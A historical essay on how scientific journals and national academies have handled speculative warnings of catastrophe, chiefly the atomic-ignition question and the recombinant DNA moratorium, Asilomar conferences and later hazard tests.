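# How Scientific Journals and Academies Have Handled Warnings of Catastrophe

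## What journals and academies do, and why warnings of catastrophe are hard for them

Several times since the Second World War, scientists have warned that a line of research or a new technology could cause a disaster of unprecedented scale. In the 1970s, biologists worried about recombinant DNA, which is genetic material spliced together from different organisms. In the 1980s, atmospheric scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could cause a "nuclear winter". Some people feared that particle colliders might create an object that could destroy the Earth. More recent warnings concern artificial intelligence and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules of life. These warnings are catastrophic-risk claims, meaning claims that some activity could kill a large share of humanity or do comparable lasting damage. They are also speculative,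 in the sense that they rest on theory, models or judgment because the feared event has never happened.

Such claims reach the rest of science mainly through journals, which print findings and arguments, and through national academies, which appoint committees to advise governments. Both have long-established routines for separating good work from bad, and these routines suit claims that somebody can check.

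### What a journal prints

A general science journal such as *Science* or *Nature* publishes several kinds of writing. The main kind is the research article, in which scientists report new results. Before accepting one, the editors send it out for peer review, in which other specialists look for errors and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The other kinds follow looser rules.

| Item | What it holds | Who writes it | Peer review |
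|---|---|---|---|
| Research article | New results, with methods and data | Researchers | Yes |
| Commentary | An expert's view of published work or of a policy question | Researchers, often at the editors' invitation | Sometimes |
| Letter | A short response or appeal | Researchers and other readers | Sometimes |
| Editorial | An opinion, often the journal's own | Editors or a guest | Rarely |
| News | Reporting | Journalists | No |

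Journal formats limit what a warning can contain. Manusights, a commercial guide for authors, lists the limits at *Science*. A letter can be up to 300 words and must discuss something the journal published in the previous three months, so a researcher cannot use one to raise a wholly new worry. A Policy Forum, one of the journal's commentary formats, runs to 2,000 to 3,000 words but draws on work already published. BioScience's (2008) rules for contributors capped editorials at 500 words and allowed no references or footnotes.

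Journals also differ in how they separate research from opinion. PLOS Climate's *What We Publish* describes a type of commentary, the Formal Comment, that goes through peer review. A reader who hears that a warning "appeared in *Science*" therefore knows little about who checked it.

### How an academy reaches a position

A national academy is a society of leading scientists who elect their own new members. Britain has the Royal Society, and the United States has the National Academy of Sciences, which works with sister academies for engineering and medicine as the National Academies. The National Academies are private, but a law quoted in their policy on committees requires the institution to "investigate, examine, experiment, and report on any subject of science or art" when the government asks.

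A National Academies study usually begins with a sponsor, often a federal agency, that will pay for an answer. As the National Academy of Engineering describes the process, staff and board members work with the sponsor to set a duration, a cost and a "statement of task", which defines the questions. The executive committee of the governing board must approve the plan, which often changes during their review. The Academies then appoint a committee of volunteers, who gather evidence, deliberate and draft. Outside experts review the draft before release. The resulting consensus report carries more weight than a collection of expert opinions because, in the words of the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), it "represents the position of the National Academies on the statement of task".

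Committee members must be independent of the sponsor and free of conflicts of interest, and the committee as a whole must be balanced. Congress wrote similar requirements into law in 1997. Critics have found that committees don't always meet these standards. The consumer group CSPI reported serious breaches of the legal requirements. POGO, a watchdog organisation, pointed to a 2011 study in which a panel argued for wider access to pain relief. Nine of the panel's 19 members reportedly had financial ties to makers of narcotic painkillers within three years of working on the study.

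Funding also makes warnings of catastrophe harder to handle, even when every committee member is honest. Someone has to request a study, and the agency best placed to do so may also fund the activity under suspicion. The people who understand the hazard well enough to sit on the committee may work in the field that would have to stop if the warning is right.

### What counts as being taken seriously

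Scientific standing, as used here, is the degree to which scientific institutions treat a claim as worth publishing, investigating and acting on, whether or not it proves true. An outsider can look for four marks of it:

1. A journal publishes the claim in its research pages.
2. A government, academy or laboratory commissions an inquiry.
3. Other researchers take up the question in work of their own.
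4. Rules or conduct change.

A claim can receive some of these without the others. Sundaram (2023) recounts in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that the recombinant DNA warning appeared in *Science* as a letter and was not based on any finding of harm. It still led to a moratorium (an agreed pause on a defined class of experiments) and then to guidelines that shaped regulation in much of the world.

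### Why catastrophe is a hard case

Peer reviewers can check the equations and assumptions behind a claim about catastrophic risk, but they cannot do science's usual final test, which is to compare the prediction with the outcome. Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can estimate the chance of extinction by counting past cases, as insurers do with house fires. Nor can anyone run the feared event at full scale, as a drug company runs a trial.

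The two possible mistakes also have very different consequences. A false alarm, which means acting on a danger that is not real, may waste money, delay useful research and embarrass the people who raised it. A missed warning means dismissing a real danger. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) borrows a comparison from his colleague Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false positives to avoid sending home a patient who is having a heart attack, while criminal courts accept some false negatives to avoid jailing the innocent. Journal editors and reviewers usually act more like courts, since they work mainly to keep false findings out of print. Price argues that where the possible loss is enormous, most of the burden of proof should shift to whoever wants to set the worry aside.

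Decision theorists have a simple rule for this. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss if it happens, and *C* the cost of a precaution that would prevent it. The precaution is worth taking when

*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a safety report puts the chance that an experiment kills everyone at one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss, *p* × *L*, is eight deaths. Suppose also that the only sure precaution is to cancel the experiment, and that 500 people would die without its medical benefits. Eight is less than 500, so the experiment should go ahead.

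The weak point is the one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observed that such a figure gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. Write *X* for the disaster and *A* for the soundness of the argument. The probability that matters is then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

In their illustration, the argument looks very solid, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw and, if it is flawed, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The second term alone is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Allowing for a flawed argument raises the expected deaths in the example above from eight to about 8,000, so the rule now favours cancelling the same experiment.

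The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, based on biomedical papers, that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Physics may do better, but peer review plainly does not bring the error rate anywhere near one in a billion. A second, independent argument helps because both arguments would have to fail together. This is a good reason to have an academy redo a calculation, provided the committee does more than repeat the original assumptions.

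The rule gives no useful guidance when there is no solid argument and *p* is little more than a guess. If honest experts would accept any value from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, the expected deaths run from less than a hundredth of one person to eight million, and anyone can get the answer they want by choosing *p*. Worse, a large enough *L* will justify almost any precaution against almost any story, an objection philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price concedes the point for tiny probabilities and says any practical response must rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. That seems right, but somebody must still decide whose expertise counts, and in science that is largely up to journals and academies.

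### Could a bomb ignite the air?

The first modern case bypassed both journals and academies. In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the explosion could heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would fuse more nuclei until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to travel by train to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, later head of the laboratory's theory division, did the calculation. He told the journalist John Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

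Fusion can spread only if it produces energy faster than the hot gas radiates it away. Bethe estimated that the gas would lose energy much faster than fusion produced it, but *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) notes that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The physicists relied on theory when they exploded the first bomb, in the Trinity test of July 1945. A year later Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a classified report. They deliberately exaggerated the danger, assuming in one version that nitrogen nuclei react at every energy as readily as their physical size would allow, and still found that the gas would lose energy faster than fusion produced it. They nevertheless called for more work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In the 1950s, young physicists made the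 measurements with an accelerator built for the purpose at Oak Ridge, and found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the measurements were needed.

There was an inquiry of a sort, and follow-up research, but all of it was secret. The public got its first explanation seven months after Hiroshima, from Bethe (1946) in a magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He explained that a bomb heats the surrounding air to about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million, and stars contain the same elements without exploding. Physicists later defended particle colliders in a similar way, by pointing to places where comparable collisions already happen in nature. Bethe called the comparison with stars supplementary evidence, since the temperatures inside stars were themselves derived from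 theory.

The case is best known for a doubtful number. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. In Buck's telling, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in one million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Taken at face value, that limit meant accepting up to about 7,000 expected deaths. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* gets this figure by multiplying three in a million by the 2.3 billion people then alive.

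There are good reasons to doubt Buck's account of her interview with Compton. The 1946 report contains no probability of ignition, only a ratio of energy lost to energy produced. Bethe said that Compton had never seen the calculations and that Buck had "completely misunderstood" him. Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. However, AI Impacts points out that Compton lived until 1962 and never disputed the article. Compton may well have named a threshold of that kind, but it is much harder to believe that anyone calculated a chance just below it.

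Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, nevertheless revived the figure in the *Bulletin* in November 1975, and officials asked the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory to re-examine whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the air. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, reported that his staff had simulated a 375-megaton explosion with fusion rates set far above any plausible value. The reactions in the air died out after adding less than 2.5% to the blast's energy, and he called ignition "completely impossible".

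Bethe's reply to Dudley was as firm: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Soon after the war, according to *Time*, he had told a Senate committee more mildly that it "seems extremely unlikely". He was right about the atmosphere, but the risk in July 1945 also depended on the probability that a handful of physicists, working in secret with no measurements of the key reaction, had made a mistake. Outside specialists could not check their reasoning while the decision was still open. The government declassified the 1946 report only in 1973, and the problem reached a journal's research pages in 1979, when Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Livermore published their analysis in *Physical Review A*.

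## How a letter from researchers became a moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments

Molecular biologists published a warning about their own recombinant DNA experiments before most people outside the field had heard of the work. Thirty years earlier, physicists had secretly settled the question of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries instructions for a cell, usually for making a protein. By 1972 biologists could cut DNA at precise points with restriction enzymes, which bacteria produce. One of these, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces of DNA it cuts can join, even if they come from different species. Biologists can use it to splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, and then put the plasmid into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Each time the bacterium divides,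 it copies the foreign gene. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, people feared that such a gene might turn a harmless microbe into one that resisted antibiotics, made a toxin or caused cancer.

The first concern about recombinant DNA experiments was cancer. Yi (2025) traces it to Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, who wanted to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into bacteria. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. When Mertz described the plan at a workshop in June 1971, Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

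The evidence of danger was thin. The fullest account is *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981. The virus SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccine, and experts whom Berg gathered in January 1973 found no sign that it had changed cancer rates among the several million people who received it. But nobody knew what the virus's genes would do inside a gut bacterium. To cause a disaster, bacteria carrying those genes would have to leave the laboratory, either survive in somebody's gut or pass the genes to microbes that could, and then do harm. Biologists could not rule out any of these steps or estimate how likely each was.

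### From a show of hands to an academy committee

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, spoke at a Gordon Research Conference. He and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used EcoRI to join two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Somebody in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." That afternoon two researchers from Cambridge, Ed Ziff and Paul Sedat, asked the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. Singer and Söll found about half an hour the next morning, the last of the conference. The participants still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine to set up a committee, and agreed to publish the request.

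Singer and Söll (1973) told the Academy's president, Philip Handler, that the technique might create "new kinds of viruses with biological activity of unpredictable nature". They wrote that most people at the conference agreed that some of the hybrid molecules could endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked for a study committee that would recommend "specific actions or guidelines should that seem necessary". In the version that *Science* printed that September, they added that the experiments might advance knowledge and improve human health. Ziff was careful too. According to The Spectator (1973), he called the risks hypothetical and pointed out that the body has defences against foreign DNA.

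Handler passed the request to the Academy's new Assembly of Life Sciences. One of its division heads replied that he was as worried about "unreasonably gloomy predictions" as about the hazards themselves. Singer suggested Berg as chairman. An academy study ordinarily has a sponsor, a formal statement of task and a committee that the academy picks for balance, but Berg, whose own laboratory had prompted the first concerns, chose the members of this committee himself. They met for one day at MIT, on 17 April 1974.

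Time's *Doomsday* reports that laboratories had by then been writing to ask for plasmids, and that some planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg remembered the geneticist Norton Zinder saying at the MIT meeting that if the group "had any guts at all", it would ask other scientists to hold off. The seven members decided to do that.

Handler did not want the group's report to look like a private letter, so in late May the group became an official committee of the Assembly, several weeks after it had reached its conclusions. The Academy's reviewers also changed the tone. Early drafts made the signers seem self-sacrificing, and the final text called on all scientists to join them. Cohen had reportedly asked to join the committee, and Berg had declined because he wanted people who worked on cancer. When Cohen learned that no plasmid expert had attended, he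 threatened to write his own letter. Berg invited him to sign the committee's letter instead, and later added Boyer and two more Stanford scientists. The letter then had eleven signers, including Cohen and Boyer, who had made the technique work and stood to lose by a pause.

### What the letter asked

Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, made four requests:

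1. Scientists everywhere should voluntarily defer two types of experiment. Type 1 meant building new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those strains did not already have. It also covered new combinations of resistance to useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combination already existed in nature. Type 2 meant joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or to other viral DNA.
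2. Scientists should carefully weigh any plan to join animal DNA to plasmids or to bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Many animal cells contain stretches of DNA that resemble parts of tumour viruses, so an experimenter might copy something dangerous without knowing it.
3. The director of the NIH should consider setting up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards, develop ways of keeping the molecules from spreading, and write guidelines.
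4. Scientists from all over the world should meet early in 1975 to decide what to do next.

The signers admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", because they had little experimental data. They also accepted that researchers would have to postpone or even abandon some worthwhile work, and that the hazards would be hard to evaluate.

*Science* printed the letter on its letters page in July 1974, and it appeared the same month in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and in *Nature*. At roughly 800 words, it would be far too long for a letter in *Science* today. It was unusually easy to obey. Researchers could tell from its definitions whether a planned experiment was covered, most work in molecular biology was not, and the proposed meeting set a date for revisiting the question. Under the rule in the previous section, the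 signers could not say what *p* was, but they had kept *C* small.

Some readers thought the letter went too far. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, wrote to *Nature* that he wished the statement had been "presented less pompously". He had some reason to object, because *Nature* had left a word out of the statement, and the printed version seemed to ban his long-standing research. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama thought some of the restrictions were too weak. He stopped his own Type 1 experiments and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum on how *E. coli* might become dangerous.

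Berg and Singer wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that researchers observed the moratorium universally. Berg and Singer had organised it, but the National Library of Medicine also says that it was universally observed. Researchers probably complied not only out of conscience but also because few laboratories could do the experiments, the laboratories' leaders knew one another, and most of the laboratories depended on a handful of public funders. That summer, the French government's research agency imposed a similar pause through its review of grants.

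### Who came to Asilomar, and what they argued about

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. About 150 scientists came, some 90 of them American. Berg made the final decisions on invitations, and nobody represented an organisation. A few lawyers also attended, as did sixteen journalists, who were admitted on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended.

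The organisers left several subjects off the programme, including biological weapons and the ethics of engineering plants, animals and people. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, explains that the recent Biological Weapons Convention seemed to have dealt with weapons. But the Soviet Union had just begun a large secret weapons programme, and members of its Asilomar delegation were involved in it. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, thinks the omissions served the conference's purpose, which was to support a decision in favour of voluntary controls under the NIH. In her view, questions about military, industrial and medical uses would have got in the way.

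Berg and Singer agree that the omission of ethics was deliberate. They say that time was short and that the applications were speculative and "certainly not imminent". This is a fair answer about altering human genes, which nobody could do then, but a weaker one about industry. As Cobb recounts, a few weeks before the meeting Berg had discovered, to his horror, that Stanford and the University of California had secretly taken out a patent on a key technique. If the news had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

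Three working groups brought proposals. Richard Novick's group, on plasmids and bacteriophages, wanted an elaborate system of classes and controls. Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics, and they had to admit they had too little. He later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". Researchers judging their own work had a stake in the answer, and Anderson had shown that they were also not the best experts on the hazard. Molecular biologists knew a great deal about DNA but much less about how infections spread. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, thought the meeting also lacked ecologists.

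The group on animal viruses thought most experiments could go ahead under existing rules for moderate-risk tumour viruses. One member, Andrew Lewis of the NIH, refused to sign because he wanted researchers to wait for "vectors" (the plasmids or viruses that carry a foreign gene into a cell) that were safer in theory. A day later the group amended its report to endorse biological as well as physical safeguards for putting viral DNA into bacteria, and Lewis signed. The last group dealt with DNA from animals, plants and other complex organisms. It put every "shotgun" experiment, in which a researcher copies random fragments of an organism's whole genome, in the highest hazard class. This dismayed people who would have to find room in the few laboratories secure enough for the work.

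James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the letter in July but now wanted to end the moratorium without categorical restrictions. Singer demanded to know what had changed in six months. According to Cobb, Watson complained that nobody could even measure the risks. Nobody disputed this, but Watson concluded that there was no basis for rules, while Singer and the other organisers took it as a reason for caution.

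Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, proposed that researchers work with bacteria and vectors so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory, an approach he called biological containment. If it worked, scientists could make an experiment safer without first agreeing on how dangerous it was. Some of the bacteriophage specialists worked late that night and had designed a safer vector on paper by morning.

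On the third day of the conference, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists that included the Harvard geneticist Jonathan Beckwith. The signers did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely alone, and they wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Science for the People's *Gene Implantation* later complained that the people in charge were almost all research directors, and argued that society would lose little by waiting, since the benefits would be worth as much in 25 years as in 20.

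That evening the lawyers described what might follow an accident, including lawsuits by injured technicians and intervention by the Secretary of Labor. One of them, Alexander Capron, recalled in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that they had warned the scientists that if they didn't take the lead in being careful, less sympathetic people would step in. According to Fredrickson, the session made the scientists determined to finish the job themselves. The organising committee stayed up all night writing a statement, and Berg had until noon the next day to get it approved.

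Participants readily voted for Brenner's proposal that work should resume with appropriate safeguards. They then argued over the details until the lunch bell rang, when Berg called for a vote on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support the statement without seeing its wording. Only four or five people voted against it, among them Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Anderson voted in favour. He explained years later that he could not be completely negative because he had not had time to consider all the issues.

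### Matching the risk to the laboratory

The published version, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), set out the main principle that containment should increase with the suspected risk. It defined four levels of containment and a class of experiments that nobody should do yet.

| Level | Examples of experiments | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
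| Minimal risk | Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low risk | Copying DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates and simpler organisms, in the safest available bacteria | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, limited access, safety cabinets for work that makes fine droplets |
| Moderate risk | Copying DNA from animal viruses, mammals or birds | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, bacteria and vectors with a reduced ability to multiply outside |
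| High risk | Making organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria and vectors |
| Deferred | Copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make a harmful product | None yet adequate |

Toxin genes stayed off limits, but researchers could now join tumour-virus DNA to plasmids, which the letter of July 1974 had asked them not to do. Hardly any new evidence about the danger had emerged since then, but weakened bacteria now seemed possible, and the statement required researchers to use them for these experiments.

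Berg and colleagues called the first estimates of risk "difficult and intuitive". They wrote that little was known about how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and nothing about whether bacteria carrying genes from complex organisms could infect animals or plants. They asked for experiments on these questions, which other scientists later carried out, and for regular reassessment of the rules.

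The Academy reviewed the statement quickly and internally. Berg submitted it on 29 April 1975. Members of the Assembly's executive committee read it, Handler commented, and the committee approved it on 20 May. *Science* published it on 6 June, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* also published it. Handler noted that the authors had written only for "the cognoscenti in the field".

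By then the rules were already in use. The NIH had set up the advisory committee that the letter requested. The committee first met on 28 February, the day after the conference, and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Tired scientists had drafted the statement overnight and approved it at lunchtime. It became policy within a day, two months before the Academy's reviewers saw it. The speed was useful because the moratorium was ending, but nobody outside the field had checked the reasoning.

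The NIH issued full guidelines in July 1976. They kept the idea of matching containment to risk and split containment into two scales. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, which required the air locks and showers used in laboratories that handle the deadliest microbes. Biological containment ran from EK1, the standard K-12 laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which rarely settles in the human bowel, to EK3. For EK2, researchers had to use strains so weakened that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required confirmation of this from tests in which animals were fed the bacteria. Physical barriers still mattered because a litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion bacteria, so spilling a litre of even an EK2 strain might leave 10,000 survivors.

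The guidelines had no criminal penalties behind them. The NIH could withhold money, however, and it paid for the vast majority of the research.

### Chargaff's attack, and the organisers' answer

In June 1976, as the NIH was finishing the guidelines, *Science* printed a long letter from Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist whose measurements of DNA had helped Watson and Francis Crick work out its structure. Chargaff reprinted it in *The Sun and the Death*, a part of his memoirs. He objected first to the choice of *E. coli*, which lives in everybody, and asked why biologists could not take the time to learn about a microbe that cannot live in people or animals. Supporters of the guidelines pointed to the weakened strains. Chargaff replied that bacteria exchange genes in the gut, so a dying strain might pass its new DNA to a healthy one. Berg and colleagues had acknowledged that bacteria take up DNA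 inside animals.

His larger argument was that people can stop splitting the atom or using aerosols, but "you cannot recall a new form of life". He also complained that the committees behind the guidelines consisted almost entirely of people who favoured the research, and that they had treated an ethical question as one of public health. He wanted Congress to ban the use of bacteria that naturally live in people, create a licensing body that represented the population, make genetic engineering a federal monopoly, and eventually move all of it to one site such as Fort Detrick, the army's former centre for biological weapons.

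Permanence is a good reason to demand more certainty before starting, and Chargaff was right about who sat on the committees. But he didn't estimate how likely the experiments were to create a harmful organism, and his argument would apply equally to any lasting change in any microbe, however harmless. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that research had since shown that DNA moves between species in nature, which weakens his claim that biologists were mixing what had been separate in nature.

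Berg and Singer answered the charge that scientists had taken over a public decision by saying that speaking openly had started a public debate, which produced a consensus for a measured approach. The United States avoided restrictive national legislation, and the NIH could loosen its strict first rules as knowledge grew. Self-regulation worked out well for researchers, but that doesn't show that a broader group would have done worse. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whose criticisms Fredrickson summarises, suggested that the organisers could have sought nominations from specialists in infectious disease and invited environmental and workplace-safety groups, though he admitted that they might then have lost control of the issues. In a television interview in March 1977, at the height of the controversy, which Distillations quotes, Berg himself said that speaking out had been right "in that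 time and place" but that he didn't know whether he would do it again.

### What the anniversary meeting concluded

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The organisers, led by the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy, tried to correct the original guest list by inviting social scientists, activists, artists and members of Indigenous groups. About a fifth of those present were young researchers. The programme now included weapons, artificial intelligence and the release of engineered organisms into the environment.

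The gathering was too varied to agree on one statement. Participants drafted "entreaties" instead, and the organisers published any that at least a tenth of the attendees endorsed. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* counts 27 of them. In one, the signers condemn the development and use of biological weapons. In another, they propose a way to assess organisms before release, and in a third they suggest tiers of access to biological AI models, patterned on laboratory safety levels. An entreaty could pass with about 30 supporters, so none carries the authority of the 1975 vote. Cobb, who took part, concludes that people should debate a technology before it is commercialised, because large financial interests make restriction very difficult afterwards.

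Critics again objected to scientists regulating themselves. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) carried an open statement in which the groups questioned the democratic legitimacy of anything the meeting might propose. GMWatch later published an account by one of the invited young researchers, who wrote that most participants effectively worked in biotechnology. A month before the open statement, Hurlbut (2025) had argued in *Taking responsibility*, published in *Science*, that the approach of 1975 secured scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually bred distrust. The open statement is some evidence for his view.

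Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan who helped lead the sessions on AI, told Michigan Public that it was appropriate in 1975 to put the experts in a room, because so few people did the work. He now thinks researchers alone should not decide, and he finds it hard to imagine such a meeting succeeding again, since the tools are cheap and widespread. One working group discussed the example of Evo 2, an AI model that predicts and generates genetic sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Within a month of publication, Rice University reports, a user had put the data back and posted the altered model online.

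## How the recombinant DNA hazard was tested and the rules relaxed

When the NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976, nobody had shown that recombinant DNA was dangerous or that it was safe. Less than five years later, researchers could do about 85% of the permitted experiments at the lowest level of containment. Several expert meetings and a few experiments led to the change.

No experiment can answer the question "Is recombinant DNA dangerous?" In the Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a report for Congress, analysts pointed out that somebody first has to name a specific harm, such as a particular disease. They then broke the harm into steps. A hazardous gene has to get into a microbe by accident, the microbe has to escape, it has to multiply and establish itself somewhere, and it has to make something that causes disease. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the chances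 of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the harm is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄

If each of the four steps had a one in a hundred chance of happening, *P* would be one in 100 million. *P* can never exceed the smallest of the four probabilities, so researchers didn't have to measure every step if they could find one that was close to impossible.

The NIH paid for tests of single steps. The Naval Biosciences Laboratory staged spills, researchers at Michigan and Tufts checked whether the weakened bacteria survived in mice and human volunteers, and a team in Texas checked whether they survived in sewage plants. Spending on these contracts peaked in 1978 at a little over half a million dollars.

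Multiplying the probabilities of each step gives the risk only for a route that somebody has thought of. If recombinant DNA passed from a dying laboratory bacterium to a healthy one in the gut, as Chargaff suggested it might, the weakness of the laboratory strain would not protect anyone.

### What the experts concluded at Falmouth

Asilomar had been short of people who understood how infections spread. The NIH and its advisers made up for this in a series of meetings, starting in Bethesda in 1976. The most influential took place at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, where 45 experts in infectious disease and microbiology discussed K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*. The Office of Technology Assessment lists three conclusions:

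1. K-12 does not flourish in the human gut.
2. Nobody had shown that the type of plasmid allowed by the guidelines spreads from K-12 to other *E. coli* in the gut.
3. K-12 does not become harmful even when researchers give it known virulence factors, the traits that help a microbe cause disease.

The third conclusion is the most persuasive because it is based on a deliberate but failed attempt to make K-12 dangerous with genes chosen for their role in disease. A microbe needs many traits working together to cause disease, so if those genes couldn't make K-12 dangerous, a random piece of frog DNA was unlikely to do so. The second conclusion bears directly on Chargaff's objection, but it is much weaker because the evidence was only that nobody had seen the transfer happen.

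At about the same time, Roy Curtiss wrote to the NIH director that his tests had persuaded him that K-12 posed no danger to people. His opinion was influential because he had earlier found some of the 1974 restrictions too weak. Biologists were also learning that plant and animal genes are built differently from bacterial genes, so a bacterium is unlikely to make a working protein from one by accident. This weakened the original fears about "shotgun" experiments.

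### What the polyoma experiments compared

The dispute had begun over a tumour virus, but the Falmouth meeting had dealt mainly with the bacterium. In January 1978 virologists from the United States and Europe met at Ascot, near London, to consider viral genes. They concluded that copying viral DNA in bacteria was no riskier than working with the infectious virus or its bare DNA, and in most cases less risky.

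*Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) names the organisers as John Tooze of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading researchers, and Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH. Rowe and Martin were already working on an experimental test of the risk, which they published with two colleagues in *Science* in 1979.

The researchers wanted a worst case, so they chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice and causes tumours in hamsters very readily. A few molecules of its DNA can cause tumours when injected into an animal. The researchers joined the viral DNA to plasmids, put it into *E. coli*, and exposed test animals to the bacteria. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, no tumours resulted. However, some of the combinations of plasmid and viral DNA did cause infections when animals received them without the bacteria,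 so joining viral DNA to a plasmid did not always disable it. The animals were apparently protected because the DNA stayed inside the bacteria.

EMBO ran its own polyoma test, which took two years to arrange and carry out. Its researchers applied the joined molecules to mouse cells in culture. None was as infective as polyoma DNA alone, and most were significantly less infective.

Most specialists reasoned that if polyoma could not infect animals from inside *E. coli*, other tumour viruses probably couldn't either. Critics replied that there might be "something special" about polyoma, and someone at a meeting of the NIH's advisory committee proposed repeating the work with several other viruses. The Office of Technology Assessment asked how many viruses would be enough, and thought the answer depended on how each person perceived the risk.

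Some critics also argued that bacteria gave viruses a new way to spread. The analysts found no evidence that viruses readily escape from bacteria and then cause infection, but the Ascot comparison still had a gap. A laboratory worker may well be safer handling cloned viral DNA than handling the virus itself. People outside the laboratory would normally encounter neither, but bacteria carrying that DNA could reach them if the bacteria could live in the gut. The reassurance about viruses therefore depended on the Falmouth finding that K-12 does not settle in the gut.

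The polyoma experiments could not answer questions about toxin genes, other species of bacteria or damage to ecosystems. About a fifth of the experiments under the guidelines used something other than K-12, but nearly all the hazard tests had used *E. coli*. Nobody could design a convincing test for a fear as broad as "massive ecological disruptions".

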